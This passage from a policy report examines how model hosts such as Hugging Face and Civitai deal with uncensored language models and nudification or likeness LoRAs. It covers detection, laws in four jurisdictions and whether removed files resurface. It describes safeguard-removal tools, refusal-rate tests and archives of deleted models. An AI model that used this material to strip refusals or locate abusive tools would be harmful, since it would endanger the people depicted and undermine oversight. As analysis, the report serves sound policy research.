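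The detector relies on someone choosing how similar two faces must be to count as the same person. It can miss degrading images in which the victim remains clothed, and it doesn't cover apps that produce a celebrity's face without a photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps, scanning 1.5 million Spaces could produce up to 15,000 false alarms, but scanning the 55 most popular image editors would produce at most one. Hugging Face could reasonably start with those editors.

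Both sides may be right about feasibility. A filter on every prompt in every Space would have to work with code that different uploaders wrote in many different ways. Testing a Space from outside is much easier, and the host can then switch off the ones that fail. Testing also intrudes less on users, because the host uses its own pictures and doesn't have to read anyone's prompts. But an uploader could change a Space after it passed, so the host would have to repeat the test.

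### Counting uncensored models

Downloadable language models are a harder case. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to count the uncensored ones on Hugging Face. They used the information on the models' pages because installing and testing hundreds of thousands of models would have taken too long.

Researchers began with 17,104 text models, found mainly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models. They built a network linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. They then labelled some of the models themselves and used these examples to train a classifier to infer whether the rest were uncensored. A model built from an uncensored one with toxic data, for instance, is probably uncensored too, regardless of how its page describes it. The classifier identified 11,598 uncensored models. It was about 99% accurate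 on labelled models, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search.

Nearly three-quarters of the models in this count are compressed versions of others, which take up less memory but add no new abilities. Lin and colleagues also include models that never had safeguards, whereas this report calls a model uncensored only if somebody has altered it. The most popular entry, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model whose developer released it without safeguards.

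A host also can't cleanly separate uncensored models from censored ones by their behaviour. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful questions to 84 of the uncensored models and 22 censored ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the questions without a recognisable refusal, and the censored ones answered 23%. A host that wanted to ban uncensored models would have to decide how often a model must refuse harmful questions to count as censored.

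Only 1,916 of the 11,598 models, or 16.52%, carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences". Lin and colleagues treat this as the share that Hugging Face had identified as breaking its policy. But uploaders can add the label themselves, and a model that answers every question doesn't necessarily break a policy that prohibits particular kinds of content. The figure is good evidence that visitors often get no warning, but weaker evidence of how many violations the company missed.

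The descriptions are more informative about purpose. Keywords on the models' pages revealed an advertised function for about 97% of them. The pages of 3,446 models advertised "not safe for work" role-play, which includes erotic, dark and self-harm themes, and those of 413 advertised offensive cybersecurity (techniques for breaking into computers). A host could run the same search on its own site every day. Uploaders would learn to write blander descriptions, as Lin and colleagues recognise, but a model that nobody can find by searching for its purpose would presumably attract fewer casual users.

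### One model removed, similar ones left up

Hugging Face's enforcement seems to follow how uploaders advertise their models. In early October 2026, it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model, whose name indicated that it was for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found in November that the same uploader still offered another altered version of GLM-5.3. Visitors had to accept conditions to get the files, and the uploader claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders' models also remained, including one described on its page as "built for offensive cybersecurity". The company did not explain why it removed one model and left the others.

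In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Its policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not prove that anyone designed it for those purposes, so it is unclear whether the policy prohibits most of these models. But that uncertainty does not explain why Hugging Face would keep a model whose page advertises it for attacks.

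One likely reason is that the company waits for complaints. Lin and colleagues say that it acts against uncensored models only when users report them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a spokeswoman, asked about models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, said that the team was "always working on identifying content" that broke the guidelines and invited people to report examples. She did not answer when asked whether the company searched for such models itself. Some of these models had come from a stricter host, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

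App stores also tend to judge products by their marketing. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps that openly offer to undress people. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) audited face-swap apps that also have innocent uses and concluded that they are mostly unsafe (*Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*).

Removing a model because of its name stops an uploader from advertising to people who want to commit crimes, and it rarely affects anyone with a different purpose. But it does little about what the remaining models can do. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The model's developer gave it that skill, and whoever altered it removed its refusals. A host that deleted every altered copy would therefore still be distributing the skill with the original.

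### The case for leaving models up

Hosts and researchers have good reasons to resist broad removals of uncensored models. Security testers, for example, attack their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, and ordinary models may refuse to help them because their requests look the same as a criminal's. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 uncensored models for professional work such as coding, security and medicine, where sensitive questions often trigger refusals.

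The uses the researchers traced on GitHub support this argument. They found 229 open-source applications built on uncensored models and judged that most had benign purposes. Only 14, or 6%, were for what they call malicious services, and all 14 offered "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling. Some of this may be lawful fiction for adults, but one program, HitlerGPT, imitates Hitler and produced toxic speeches when the researchers tested it. Role-play of this kind was more common in their sample of 52 commercial websites, where 37 offered it and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, but the researchers had searched specifically for sites that advertised uncensored services.

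Researchers also need access to uncensored models to study the problem. Lin and colleagues could check their classifier only by running such models themselves. Andrew Arditi, who helped establish the science behind one way of removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether hosts should allow these models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, was more relaxed and said it merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

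GitHub faced a similar dispute in 2021, when it removed a demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email software that hackers were already attacking. Security researchers objected that publishing such code after a fix is available is normal practice, and some were suspicious because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule than it had first proposed. It now concentrates on cases where attackers use its servers to deliver malicious code during an attack, and it can block automated downloads while still letting people download the file by hand. The rule works because GitHub can observe that kind of misuse directly, but a model host can't observe how people use a language model on their own computers.

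The objection to the hosts' position is about scale. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but says this is different from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. The difference matters most for people with little skill or patience, who probably outnumber the determined criminals.

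Hosts also say moderation is expensive. Gorwa and Veale took this seriously in early 2024, when Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees. They recommended that hosts scan descriptions for keywords, employ staff to look for harmful models, and give outsiders a standard form for the evidence needed to show what a model does. Cost is a weaker excuse for Hugging Face now that NVIDIA has agreed to buy it.

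### Which harms can a host recognise?

A host can most easily recognise a harm that is visible in the model's output, such as a sexual image of a real person, where the picture shows both the face and the nudity. Harm is harder to recognise in code that breaks into a computer, because a hired security tester and a thief may need exactly the same program.

| Harm | If the host stores the file | If the host runs the model |
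|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of a named celebrity | Often clear from the name, tags or samples | Detectable with face recognition |
| Undressing anyone in a photograph | Clear if advertised, otherwise only by testing | Detectable by comparing the input with the output |
| Sexual images of a private person, from a model trained on their photographs | Usually hidden unless someone complains | Nudity detectable, identity usually not |
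| Help with breaking into computers | Clear only if advertised | Request visible, permission to attack not |

The case for removal is strongest for models that combine a named person's likeness with sexual content. Such a model has few legitimate uses without that person's consent, so deleting it does little harm to other users. A likeness alone does not justify removal, as the singing Xi Jinping model showed. Civitai lets people make sexual deepfakes by combining a harmless-looking celebrity model with a pornographic one, so a host that examines each file separately can miss the harm.

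Uploaders can also hide whom a model depicts. In 2023, Civitai's policy was to have a human moderator review new images from any model marked as depicting a real person, but the check seemed to depend on the uploader marking the model. Some uploaders used coded names instead. The site also let users offer rewards for models of particular people. If the target is someone's former partner, the host has no public photograph to compare with the images, and the victim may not find out about the model until the images circulate.

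General capability is the hardest to deal with, and it is where the difference between storing a model and running it matters most. A host that runs a coding model can watch for an account that asks the model to attack one company after another, and suspend that account without affecting other users. If the host only stores the model, it has to make one decision for all users before anyone downloads it, when there is no misuse to examine.

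## What does the law require of model hosts?

In June 2026 one Hugging Face user was offering more than a dozen files for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including a former Trump cabinet official and sitting members of Congress. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes them as LoRAs, small add-ons that fine-tune an image model, in this case to produce one person's likeness. The file names showed that they were meant for a model that mainly makes pornography. Hugging Face's policy prohibits such files, and Transformer sent the company a list of links. A host's legal duties after receiving such a list depend on the country.

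| | What the host must do about the file | What it risks by doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Remove or block it quickly, if it is illegal | Losing its protection from liability |
| United Kingdom | Remove or block it promptly | Prosecution for supplying the tool |
| United States | Nothing under federal law, if the target is an adult | Lawsuits under some state laws, with uncertain prospects |
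| China | Delete it, keep a record and report it | Penalties, and a share of the liability to the victim |

### Three types of duty

Under liability after notice, a host is not liable for a harmful file until it learns about that file, and then it has to act. A duty to monitor requires the host to search the files it already stores for harmful ones. A duty to screen requires it to check a file before anyone can download it.

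A host that is liable only after notice has good reason to answer complaints, though it may also delete lawful files that attract them. It has no reason to search for unlawful files, because anything its staff find counts as knowledge and can make it liable. A duty to monitor reduces the benefit of not knowing, but the host will still prefer cheap searches, such as checking names and tags, unless a regulator specifies something better.

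Screening uploads can stop a file before the first download, but it affects every uploader. Spending ten minutes on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. A host required to screen uploads would have to rely on software, or accept files only from people and companies it already knows.

### The EU's notice procedure

Gorwa and Veale wrote in early 2024 that model marketplaces were in "a sort of regulatory vacuum", because neither platform law nor AI law clearly covered them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to hosts of all sizes since February 2024. It protects a host from liability for what users store as long as the host doesn't know that the content is illegal. In a claim for damages, the host also loses protection if it knew facts that made the illegality obvious. Once the host knows, it must remove or block the content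 "expeditiously", but the act sets no deadline in hours or days.

Anyone can send a host a notice. It should explain why the file is illegal, give the exact web address, and normally include the sender's name and email address. The notice legally gives the host knowledge of the illegality only if a careful host could recognise it without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a LoRA that combines a politician's name with a pornographic model is much more likely to pass this test than one about a general image editor.

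The host must then decide whether to remove the file and tell the sender its decision. If it removes the file, it must give the uploader reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also let the uploader appeal, and must suspend people who frequently upload obviously illegal content. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

A host that ignores a valid notice loses its protection from liability, but the victim still needs a national law that holds the host responsible. EU countries can't require a host to search everything it stores. A host that searches voluntarily keeps its protection, though it must act on what it finds.

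Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU also have to assess and reduce the wider risks of their services. Hugging Face has a reported 18 million users worldwide, well below this threshold, although the legal count includes visitors without accounts.

### Is a model file illegal content?

The DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either "in itself or in relation to an activity".

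A model could be illegal in itself if it contains illegal material. Courts have begun to consider this in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court held that language models that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training photographs. The models and the evidence differed, so a host can't conclude much from either case about a LoRA trained on lawful photographs of a politician.

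The other possibility is that the file itself is lawful but offering it is illegal, much as a lawful photograph of a handbag can advertise a counterfeit. This applies only if another law prohibits supplying the file. The obvious candidate is the AI Act's new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent.

### Does the EU ban reach hosts?

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans supplying an AI system if the supplier intends it to make intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans supplying a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification.

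The second situation could cover many ordinary image editors, including some of the models that undressed a woman in AI Forensics' tests. The introductory notes to the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering outputs. According to the notes, what a supplier must do about reported misuse depends on how it released the system, for example as open source. A developer that can't recall a published model could use this to argue that it has done enough.

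None of these provisions mentions hosts, so a host's duties depend on the AI Act's definitions. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as the provider. The guidelines concern general-purpose models, but the same reasoning would make the person who uploads a LoRA to Hugging Face responsible for it, rather than Hugging Face itself.

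The AI Act also has a category for distributors, companies that pass on a system someone else supplied, which would suit a host better. But the ban applies to "placing on the market", which means only the first supply in the EU, so it does not seem to cover distributors.

A host that only stores files is probably not a deployer either, since a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The law firm Covington reports that, under the Commission's separate guidelines on transparency, platforms that only pass on other people's AI-generated content are not deployers.

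Even the uploader may fall outside the ban. It covers AI systems, and according to the AI Act's introductory notes, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A LoRA is not a complete model. The definition of supply also requires a commercial activity, which may exclude a hobbyist who gives files away.

*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the criticism that a ban aimed at apps will miss the point because the tools are on Hugging Face. This seems largely right for stored files, since the ban does not directly apply to a host that only stores a LoRA. It can apply indirectly if the upload itself breaks the ban and someone sends a valid notice under the DSA, but both gaps in the previous paragraph would have to close first.

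A host that runs models would find it harder to argue that it is not a provider. Civitai supplies its own image generator under its own name, so it is probably the provider of that AI system. Hugging Face's Spaces are a less clear case, because uploaders supply the apps but Hugging Face runs them on its machines. The Commission could clarify this in its draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times.

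The ban on use also has a large gap, because the AI Act's duties do not apply to people who use a system for purely personal purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is therefore probably outside the Act, which leaves the case to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to produce such an image and then share it publicly, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

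### The UK's offence of supplying a tool

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence in England and Wales, from 29 June 2026, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence can cover a LoRA as well as a finished app. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

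Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused was supplying the thing for this use. They don't have to prove what the accused intended. It would be hard to think of another use for a file that combines a politician's name with a pornographic model.

Consent matters only for the defence, not for whether something counts as a generator. To use the defence, the accused must prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who had not consented. Someone who posts a downloadable file will find this difficult, because they can't see whose picture a user puts into it.

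Hosts have a separate exemption for storing what users upload. It applies if the host did not know at the time of upload that the file was or contained such a generator, and promptly removed or blocked the file after finding out. A host that received Transformer's list and left the files up would lose the exemption and could be prosecuted as a supplier. Any director or manager who consented to or connived in the offence could also be prosecuted.

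The exemption gives hosts a reason not to screen uploads. A host loses its protection if it inspects every upload, recognises a generator and lets it through, but a host that doesn't screen stays protected until somebody complains. This is a milder version of the problem that the Prodigy ruling created.

The Online Safety Act partly makes up for this. Sites where users share content must assess and reduce the risk that people will use them to commit or facilitate certain "priority" offences. In January 2026 the government announced that it would add two offences to the list: creating a fake intimate image of an adult and asking somebody else to create one (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The act probably covers Hugging Face because it defines content to include data of any kind. Once these offences are on the list, the company would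 find it hard to justify waiting for complaints about files with "nude" in their names.

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says that platforms must meet a new deadline to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. The amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) defines this content by reference to the offences of sharing an image, so the deadline does not seem to cover the tool that made it.

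### The United States: images, but not tools

The main federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, also focuses on images. It criminalized knowingly publishing an intimate image of someone, real or realistically faked, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

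A model host probably counts as such a platform. If the page for a LoRA shows sample nudes of the politician, the host must delete the samples when she asks. It may keep hosting the LoRA, which can produce thousands more, because the file is not an image.

Section 230, the 1996 law that overrode the Prodigy decision, makes it difficult to sue the host. Courts may not treat a host as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and an uploaded model fits that description fairly well. The law also protects hosts that remove objectionable material in good faith, so an American host can search its files without the risk that Prodigy faced. But it does not require hosts to search their files or act on what they find.

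Section 230 might not protect a host that runs the model. The user supplied only the prompt, so a court could decide that the company whose machines generated the picture helped to create it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this question.

Some states have gone further than Congress. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is best known for protecting musicians from voice clones, but it also lets people sue anyone who makes available a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice, if the supplier knows that the person did not authorise it. A LoRA trained on photographs of a politician closely fits that description. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, targets companies that keep deepfake pornography services running. If a supplier receives evidence that it is supporting such a service and does not stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it is responsible.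 A general model host could be supplying such a service without being one itself.

How far these laws reach hosts depends partly on Section 230's exception for intellectual property. State law treats the right to control commercial use of one's likeness as intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state law. The court for California and its neighbours has limited the exception to federal rights, while the court for Pennsylvania and New Jersey allowed a television presenter to use a state right against Facebook in 2021. The same politician might therefore be able to sue in Philadelphia but not in San Francisco.

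### When does serving a wrongdoer make a firm liable?

Even without Section 230, a victim would have to show that the host shares responsibility for what its users did. The Supreme Court has made this harder in two recent cases.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies had helped the group by letting it use their sites, despite knowing in general that it did so. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a company aids and abets an attack only if it takes part consciously and culpably, and that failing to remove users was not enough. The court said the result could differ for a company that provides unusually dangerous goods, and a victim might argue that a file made only to undress her in images fits that description.

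*Cox v. Sony* (2026) involved an internet provider with much more specific knowledge. A monitoring company notified Cox of more than 160,000 cases in which its subscribers' connections were linked to copyright infringement (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, 2026). Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts, but the music companies thought this inadequate and won a billion-dollar verdict. The Supreme Court reversed it in March. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that a company does not become liable just by continuing to provide service when it knows about infringement. Seven justices joined the opinion, and the other two agreed only with the result.

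The copyright owner must now prove that the company intended the infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* sets out two ways to do so, by showing either that the company induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. By analogy, Hugging Face looks fairly safe, since its policy prohibits these files and most of its models have nothing to do with nudity. A site that lets users offer rewards for models of particular people, as Civitai did, comes closer to inducement.

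*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it does not prevent a state from passing a statute that makes hosts liable after notice. Without one, a notice has much less force in the United States than in Europe, and an American host that removes the politician's LoRA would do so mostly to protect its reputation.

### China's checks before listing

China relies more on screening, though mainly of apps. Rules in force since January 2023 cover "deep synthesis", technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Before an app store lists such an app, it must check whether the developer has completed any security assessment and algorithm filing that the law requires. It must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Since September 2025, a store must also ask every developer whether its app generates content with AI. If it does, the store must check the developer's material on how the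 app labels its output.

The 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to complete an assessment and a filing if they could influence opinion or mobilise people. Face-editing apps must also tell users to get consent from the person shown.

In Kraakman's terms, the store is mostly a "bouncer" that checks whether developers have filed the required documents. This takes little effort because the government has already decided what developers must submit. But the store may have to exclude a harmless app because its small foreign developer has filed nothing, and an app with the right filings can still have a weakness that lets people turn a photograph of someone clothed into a nude image.

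These rules do not clearly apply to a site that only stores model files, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, but general internet law does. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a network operator that discovers prohibited material from a user, including pornography, must stop it from spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. The Civil Code prohibits using technology to fake a person's likeness in violation of their rights. It also lets the victim notify the host, which shares liability for any further harm if it does not act in time. A Chinese host that receives the politician's complaint therefore has a strong incentive to delete the file and very little to defend the uploader.

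### Enforcement so far

No authority in the four jurisdictions is known to have penalized a model host for storing a tool of this kind. The UK offence and the EU ban are months old at most, so the lack of known penalties is weak evidence of how authorities will use them.

UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators for the EU's AI Act when the ban took effect, and that appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. On the same day, 81 members of the European Parliament called for investigations of platforms, app stores and advertising services as well as AI providers.

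Payne Hicks Beach's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) lists no British fines against model hosts, only against other kinds of site. The online regulator Ofcom has fined pornography companies up to £1.35 million, and the message board 4chan is contesting its fines in US courts. When a suicide forum refused to pay £950,000, people in the UK lost access to the site unless they used a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Prosecuting Hugging Face would raise similar difficulties, because the tools offence explicitly covers acts abroad by British companies but not by foreign ones. Prosecutors would have to show that Hugging Face had supplied the file in England and Wales.

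Australia has come closest to enforcement against a host. Its industry standards include a category for sites that distribute AI models. In late 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians were misusing models from the site to make child sexual abuse material. The company changed its terms to require account holders worldwide to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make such material or pro-terrorist content. Hugging Face must enforce the terms when it learns of a breach. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

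Changing the terms took little effort, and the effect of the change depends on what Hugging Face removes. The LoRAs of American politicians were on the site about seven months later, although Hugging Face's own ban on sexual content without consent already covered them. They do not directly test the Australian terms, because they depicted adults.

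## Do refused users go elsewhere?

When a host deletes a LoRA of a politician, someone who wanted it can look for a copy on another site, train a new one, use a method that needs no LoRA, pay someone to make the images, or give up. To measure displacement, researchers must count harmful use before and after a refusal, both at the firm that refused and at the alternatives. They have done this for piracy, drugs and cyberattacks. The evidence for AI is less complete, and much of it comes from one case, Civitai's decision in May 2025 to ban models of real people.

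### Civitai before the ban

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used a different label, Civitai's own marker for models of real people. They found it on 33,804 of the site's 221,304 LoRAs and similar add-ons, or about 15%, and identified 8,243 different people by name.

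"Celebrity" was a loose term, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the hundred most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. These hundred made up 0.3% of all the models but almost 10% of the downloads. Nearly half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model each, while one user had shared 975.

A ban could not have made likeness models unobtainable. According to Hawkins and colleagues, people could train one from about 20 photographs, in as little as 15 minutes, on a high-end home graphics card. Other hosts existed, but few people used them to share likeness models while Civitai was available. In a narrower sample of fairly popular models from two families, the same study found 1,884 likeness models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face.

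### How the ban came about

Civitai had first tried a narrower rule. In August 2024 it prohibited "bounties" (paid requests) for depictions of real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that such requests continued afterwards. Users have no reason to leave a supplier that still serves them, so an unenforced ban provides no evidence about whether refused users go elsewhere.

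Payment companies then put pressure on the site, and Civitai stopped people from earning money with content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for "Buzz", the currency they spend on generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

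On the same day, Civitai announced that it would ban all models designed to produce real people's likenesses. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the makers of sexual deepfakes, "at least temporarily". Civitai attributed the ban partly to new rules in the United States and Europe, so we can't tell from it what payment pressure alone would have achieved.

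The pressure soon reached Tensor.Art, an obvious substitute that also lets users share models and generate images. It said it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic and celebrity models because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that makers of these models were running out of easy places to host them. Civitai's ban covered only its own site, but a payment company that serves several hosts can influence all of them at once. In this case, the pressure also pushed out lawful adult content.

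### The files survived, but using them became harder

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, more than the earlier counts because users were adding almost 2,400 a month by the end of 2024. Users started organising an archive on the chat service Discord before the ban took effect, and somebody wrote software to upload models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there.

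About a tenth of the models had therefore reappeared on the best-known alternative host. Many others must still exist on people's own computers, because the average "Celebrity" model had been downloaded more than 430 times. The archivists probably saved the most popular models first, in which case 5,000 files could meet far more than a tenth of the demand.

The copies were much harder to find and use than the originals. Before the ban, a visitor could search Civitai for a celebrity's name. On Hugging Face, the archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for the celebrity found nothing. Users had to know about a separate website, enter the model's old name, address or digital fingerprint, and follow a link to the copy. They then needed to own or rent a computer that could run it, whereas Civitai would generate the images for them.

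Some people probably give up at each of these steps, so the survival of a file is a poor measure of displacement. As an invented example, if the copies cover 70% of what refused users want, but only 30% of those users go through the extra steps, then 21% end up with a copy. 404 Media did not report how often people downloaded the copies.

### What people did after the ban

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) came closest to observing the users who had to find something else. It analysed 282,154 posts from 4chan threads about making sexual deepfakes, written between 9 June and 21 November 2025. Mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources rose briefly in July and August, and the paper suggests that people may have moved there from Civitai. But the data begin 17 days after the ban, so they can't show whether the threads were quieter before it. The rise also came two months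 after the ban and might have another cause, such as the release of a better model.

People who could not make the images themselves had little success asking others. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for images and found replies that fulfilled only 62 of them, or 0.4%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers read only text and their software missed some replies. Even so, asking on a forum looks like a poor replacement for a site that produces the image within seconds.

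Some users learned to make images themselves. Of 172 named users who posted images, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually by joining the conversation. Forty of those 71 had been in contact with "educators", who shared guides and answered technical questions, before posting their first image. The study doesn't report how many users got the same help and never posted an image, so it is unclear how much difference the help made. The researchers also couldn't follow anonymous users over time, and more than 95% of the posts were anonymous.

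In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied another 4chan board for 41 days from late January to early March 2026, about eight months after the ban. They found 24,105 sexual fakes of real people, almost 600 a day. Production had not stopped, but without a count from before the ban, we can't tell whether it had fallen.

The same study gives the best evidence on where people now get the models. It found working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as suitable for sexual content. One public archive supplied 98.7% of them, and 63% of the models shared through that archive had been deleted from their original host at least once. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should concentrate on blocking harmful models before publication.

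The researchers counted only links that still worked, so the 63% is not a survival rate. A model that Civitai had deleted and nobody had saved would not appear in the count. The figures do show that the people on this board depended almost entirely on one archive. They might struggle if it closed, though other sites are competing for them. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, cites a GitHub list of Civitai mirrors and a blog post by SeaArt, an image-generation site, on how to find deleted Civitai models.

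Users also need likeness models less and less, since image editors and video models can work from a single photograph. In Cui and colleagues' data, 56% of the fakes, and 60% of the videos, depicted people who were not celebrities. Few of those people would have had a model on Civitai. Even a fully effective ban on likeness models would therefore not have prevented most of the abuse on this board.

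Cui and colleagues describe this as a shift away from celebrities, who made up nearly all of the targets in earlier research. But the earlier studies examined marketplaces and model hosts, and one of the main marketplaces allowed only celebrities as targets, so some of the apparent shift may just reflect where researchers looked.

Civitai also kept many models that make sexual images but are not built to depict a particular person. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms used for abusive models, found more than 29,000 results, and raised particular concern about Civitai. The terms included "realistic" and "girl", so many of the results are probably harmless. But anyone who has saved a celebrity's LoRA can still combine it with a pornographic model the ban does not cover.

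### Copies of uncensored language models

The ban on likeness models affected one type of file on one site. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a larger trade in uncensored language models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies each. Most people want the copies because they are compressed to run on an ordinary computer. The report concludes that removing an original "does not meaningfully reduce availability".

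The average number of copies per original varied widely by producer. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's had fewer than two each. The models a host would most want to remove may therefore have the most copies.

However, all 8,164 copies were on Hugging Face. If the company deletes an original but leaves the copies up, the removal is incomplete, and users who download a copy haven't gone to another supplier. 10a Labs found the models by searching for keywords and listing everything that known producers had published, which Hugging Face could also do. Displacement starts only when the copies are gone too and people turn to other libraries, file-sharing networks or their own disks.

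Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in the report, so Hugging Face could have a large effect by acting against a few distributors. Removing the uncensored models of all three would delete about 4,200 copies but leave nearly 4,000 others, along with the originals. The effect on users would depend on how many models then had no compressed copy left, which 10a Labs does not report.

One of the three accounts, which had published 936 of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The removal could have served as a test, but 10a Labs gives no count from after it, saying only that copies of the models persist elsewhere. Other people could also take over the work fairly easily, since at least 1,011 accounts repackage uncensored models and much of the process is automated. Closing a whole account can also remove many other models. Another of the three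 accounts had published more than 26,000 models, of which only a small part were uncensored.

A user who can't find an uncensored model may be able to make one. Until November 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of how language models work. A free tool called Heretic then reduced the task to a single command, and the number of new uncensored originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. While the ordinary version of a model can still be downloaded, deleting the uncensored versions delays a skilled user by perhaps an afternoon.

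Less skilled users depend more on convenience. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. The number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before Heretic had increased the supply of models, around the time Ollama's library was becoming easy to use. Ollama appeared in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. Dolphin, the most popular family of models, powered 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library.

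This suggests that Ollama could do more to limit casual use than Hugging Face could by deleting obscure originals. But the only evidence is timing. Ollama was becoming popular with all kinds of developers in 2025, and 10a Labs did not compare these applications with similar ones built on ordinary models. Ollama can also fetch compressed models directly from Hugging Face with one command, so removing Dolphin from its library would achieve little unless Hugging Face removed it too.

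Deleting one file at a time is nearly pointless because copies remain, and someone with technical skill will get an uncensored model whatever the hosts do. Coordinated action by the few distributors that make these models convenient to use might still reduce the number of applications built on them. It would also burden lawful developers, because 10a Labs classed only 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. A language model made that judgement without human checks.

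### When a supplier drops a whole site

A website is harder to copy than a file. MrDeepFakes was the best-known site for sexual deepfake videos, with a large archive, a forum and a market for custom work. It closed on 4 May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn, data had been lost, and the site would not return.

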